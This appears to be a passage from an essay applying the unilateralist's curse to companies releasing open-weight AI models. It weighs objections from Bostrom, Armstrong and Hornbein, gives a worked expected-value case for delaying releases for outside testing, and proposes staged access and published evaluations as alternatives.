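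Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection in the 2013 working paper that is missing from the 2016 article. The principle helps groups coordinate, and some groups are already too powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss could destroy the cartel by leaving, and everyone outside it is better off if the bosses leave whenever they feel like it. But the bosses might even believe that they are serving the common good, in which case the principle would require them to stay.

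This objection is especially strong for open weights. Suppose three companies have the strongest AI models and keep them closed. A fourth catches up and believes that the other three are about to gain control over much of the economy. Under the principle, it should consult its peers, but these are the three companies whose power it wants to break. They would lose money and influence if it published its weights. Even if they were sincere, they might have come to see themselves as the right people to be in charge.

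The companies could keep the technology to themselves without conspiring, if each took the others' restraint as a reason for its own. If they openly agreed not to give their products away, a competition regulator would ask why. A company that releases its models and shares Zuckerberg's fears can fairly say that following the principle would mean letting the other side decide the dispute.

### Would the public side with the releaser?

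Widening the electorate answers part of this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many outsiders would have voted for Ellsberg's leak, including much of the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere. The people Schindler and Tubman rescued would certainly have voted for the rescues. In these cases the problem was asking the wrong people, and the principle gives a better answer once those who suffered can vote.

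Companies that release weights can't count on the same support. Respondents in the American polls favour mandatory testing and an off switch, which are hard to combine with publishing frontier models as soon as a company sees fit. Zuckerberg can reasonably reject a vote among his competitors, but that is no argument against a decision by an independent public body. Someone who also fears government control of AI could still object, and would have a point if the body answered to a single state.

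Ellsberg's leak also showed people what their government had been hiding, so that they could judge it. But publishing Muse Spark Open did not reveal what Anthropic or OpenAI was doing. Outsiders can learn about AI in general from an open model, but not how a rival company uses its power.

The historical record is also less favourable to mavericks than it looks. People may remember the successes better than the failures, especially if the successes were fewer but more dramatic. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues add that humanity may have been lucky. Thousands of separate inventions can amount to one large bet that science will turn out well, and winning that bet doesn't prove it was wise.

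Alternatively, the curse may have done some good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If so, it matters whether that bias still exists. AI developers face little pressure to conform by keeping their weights private, since the Chinese state, much of the American technology industry and many researchers praise openness. But a company with a leading model to sell has a strong commercial reason to keep it closed, which could hold back some good releases. The principle is therefore needed more for models whose developers lose nothing by publishing them than for OpenAI's and Google's flagship models.

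### What later checks can fix

Armstrong gives another reason why acting alone often works out well. Most entrepreneurs are too optimistic, and someone starting a company should take that as a warning. Yet society benefits when many people try, because most of the bad ideas fail in the market. The same people would do great damage if nothing could stop a bad idea once it had started.

Armstrong thought that large technology companies such as Google and Facebook needed to take the curse into account, because they can give a product to so many people at once that governments may be unable to take it away. He didn't rule out their going ahead, but he thought they shouldn't rely on their first, naive judgement. He thought small companies had less need to worry because governments could more easily stop them later. That reasoning doesn't apply to open weights, since a release by Z.ai is as permanent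 as one by Meta, a much larger company.

Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. He thinks people in such areas already understand the dangers, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. Neither is clearly true of AI, since experts disagree widely about the danger and several of the main developers that release open weights say they are acting for the public good.

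Because a release is permanent, it helps to learn more before deciding. Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. Three months of outside testing would show which, but the delay would reduce the value of a good release from 2 to 1.8. Publishing at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the developer publishes only if the release is good, and gains 1.8 half the time.

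A releaser could reply that a delay can also do permanent harm. If there were a 10% chance that a rival would use the three months to gain lasting control, a loss of 10, waiting would be worth −0.1 and the developer should publish at once. Zuckerberg's remark that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable suggests he takes this possibility seriously. But most published models have trailed the best closed ones, so releasing them a few months earlier would not have taken the lead from anyone. The argument for haste is strongest for a release at the frontier, where the possible harm is also greatest.

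### Ways to dissent without publishing

A commenter on Hornbein's essay suggests the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A group needs members who think for themselves, and they can do that without acting alone. Galileo could have followed this version of the principle, because he was arguing for an idea, which people could reject.

A company that considers its rivals too cautious can publish its test results and challenge them to explain what they fear. It can give outside researchers private access to the weights, or offer customers their own copies under contract. It can also open a model in stages, starting with defenders and independent evaluators, and decide whether to release it publicly after seeing their results. Even Ellsberg tried to get senators to make the Pentagon Papers public before he went to the newspapers.

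These alternatives give a company most of what it wants if its aim is to help security teams, support research or make European customers less dependent on American suppliers. They do less for someone who thinks people should own their AI systems outright, since the company still chooses who gets a copy. Deferring would be a real loss for that person. Outside review could limit the loss if the reviewers had a deadline and no stake in the outcome, so that competitors with closed models couldn't block a release by never being satisfied.

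Most of the companies did not try these alternatives long enough to learn much. Mistral came closest with its preview of Large 4, but it had already set the publication date. DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 about eight months after the weights, and Meta released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready. Sharing the evidence first would have delayed the releases by weeks or months.

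For models like Large 4 or gpt-oss, the principle would probably have required little more than this, because developers had already published models of similar ability. It would have required more of Z.ai, because the other developers known to have models that could build complete attacks had kept them closed, and Z.ai's own delay showed that it saw some danger. Unless Z.ai could show that a suitable group of outsiders would have approved of releasing the weights, it should have kept GLM-5.3 available only as a service until independent testers had tried to break the safeguards, and for longer if they succeeded.
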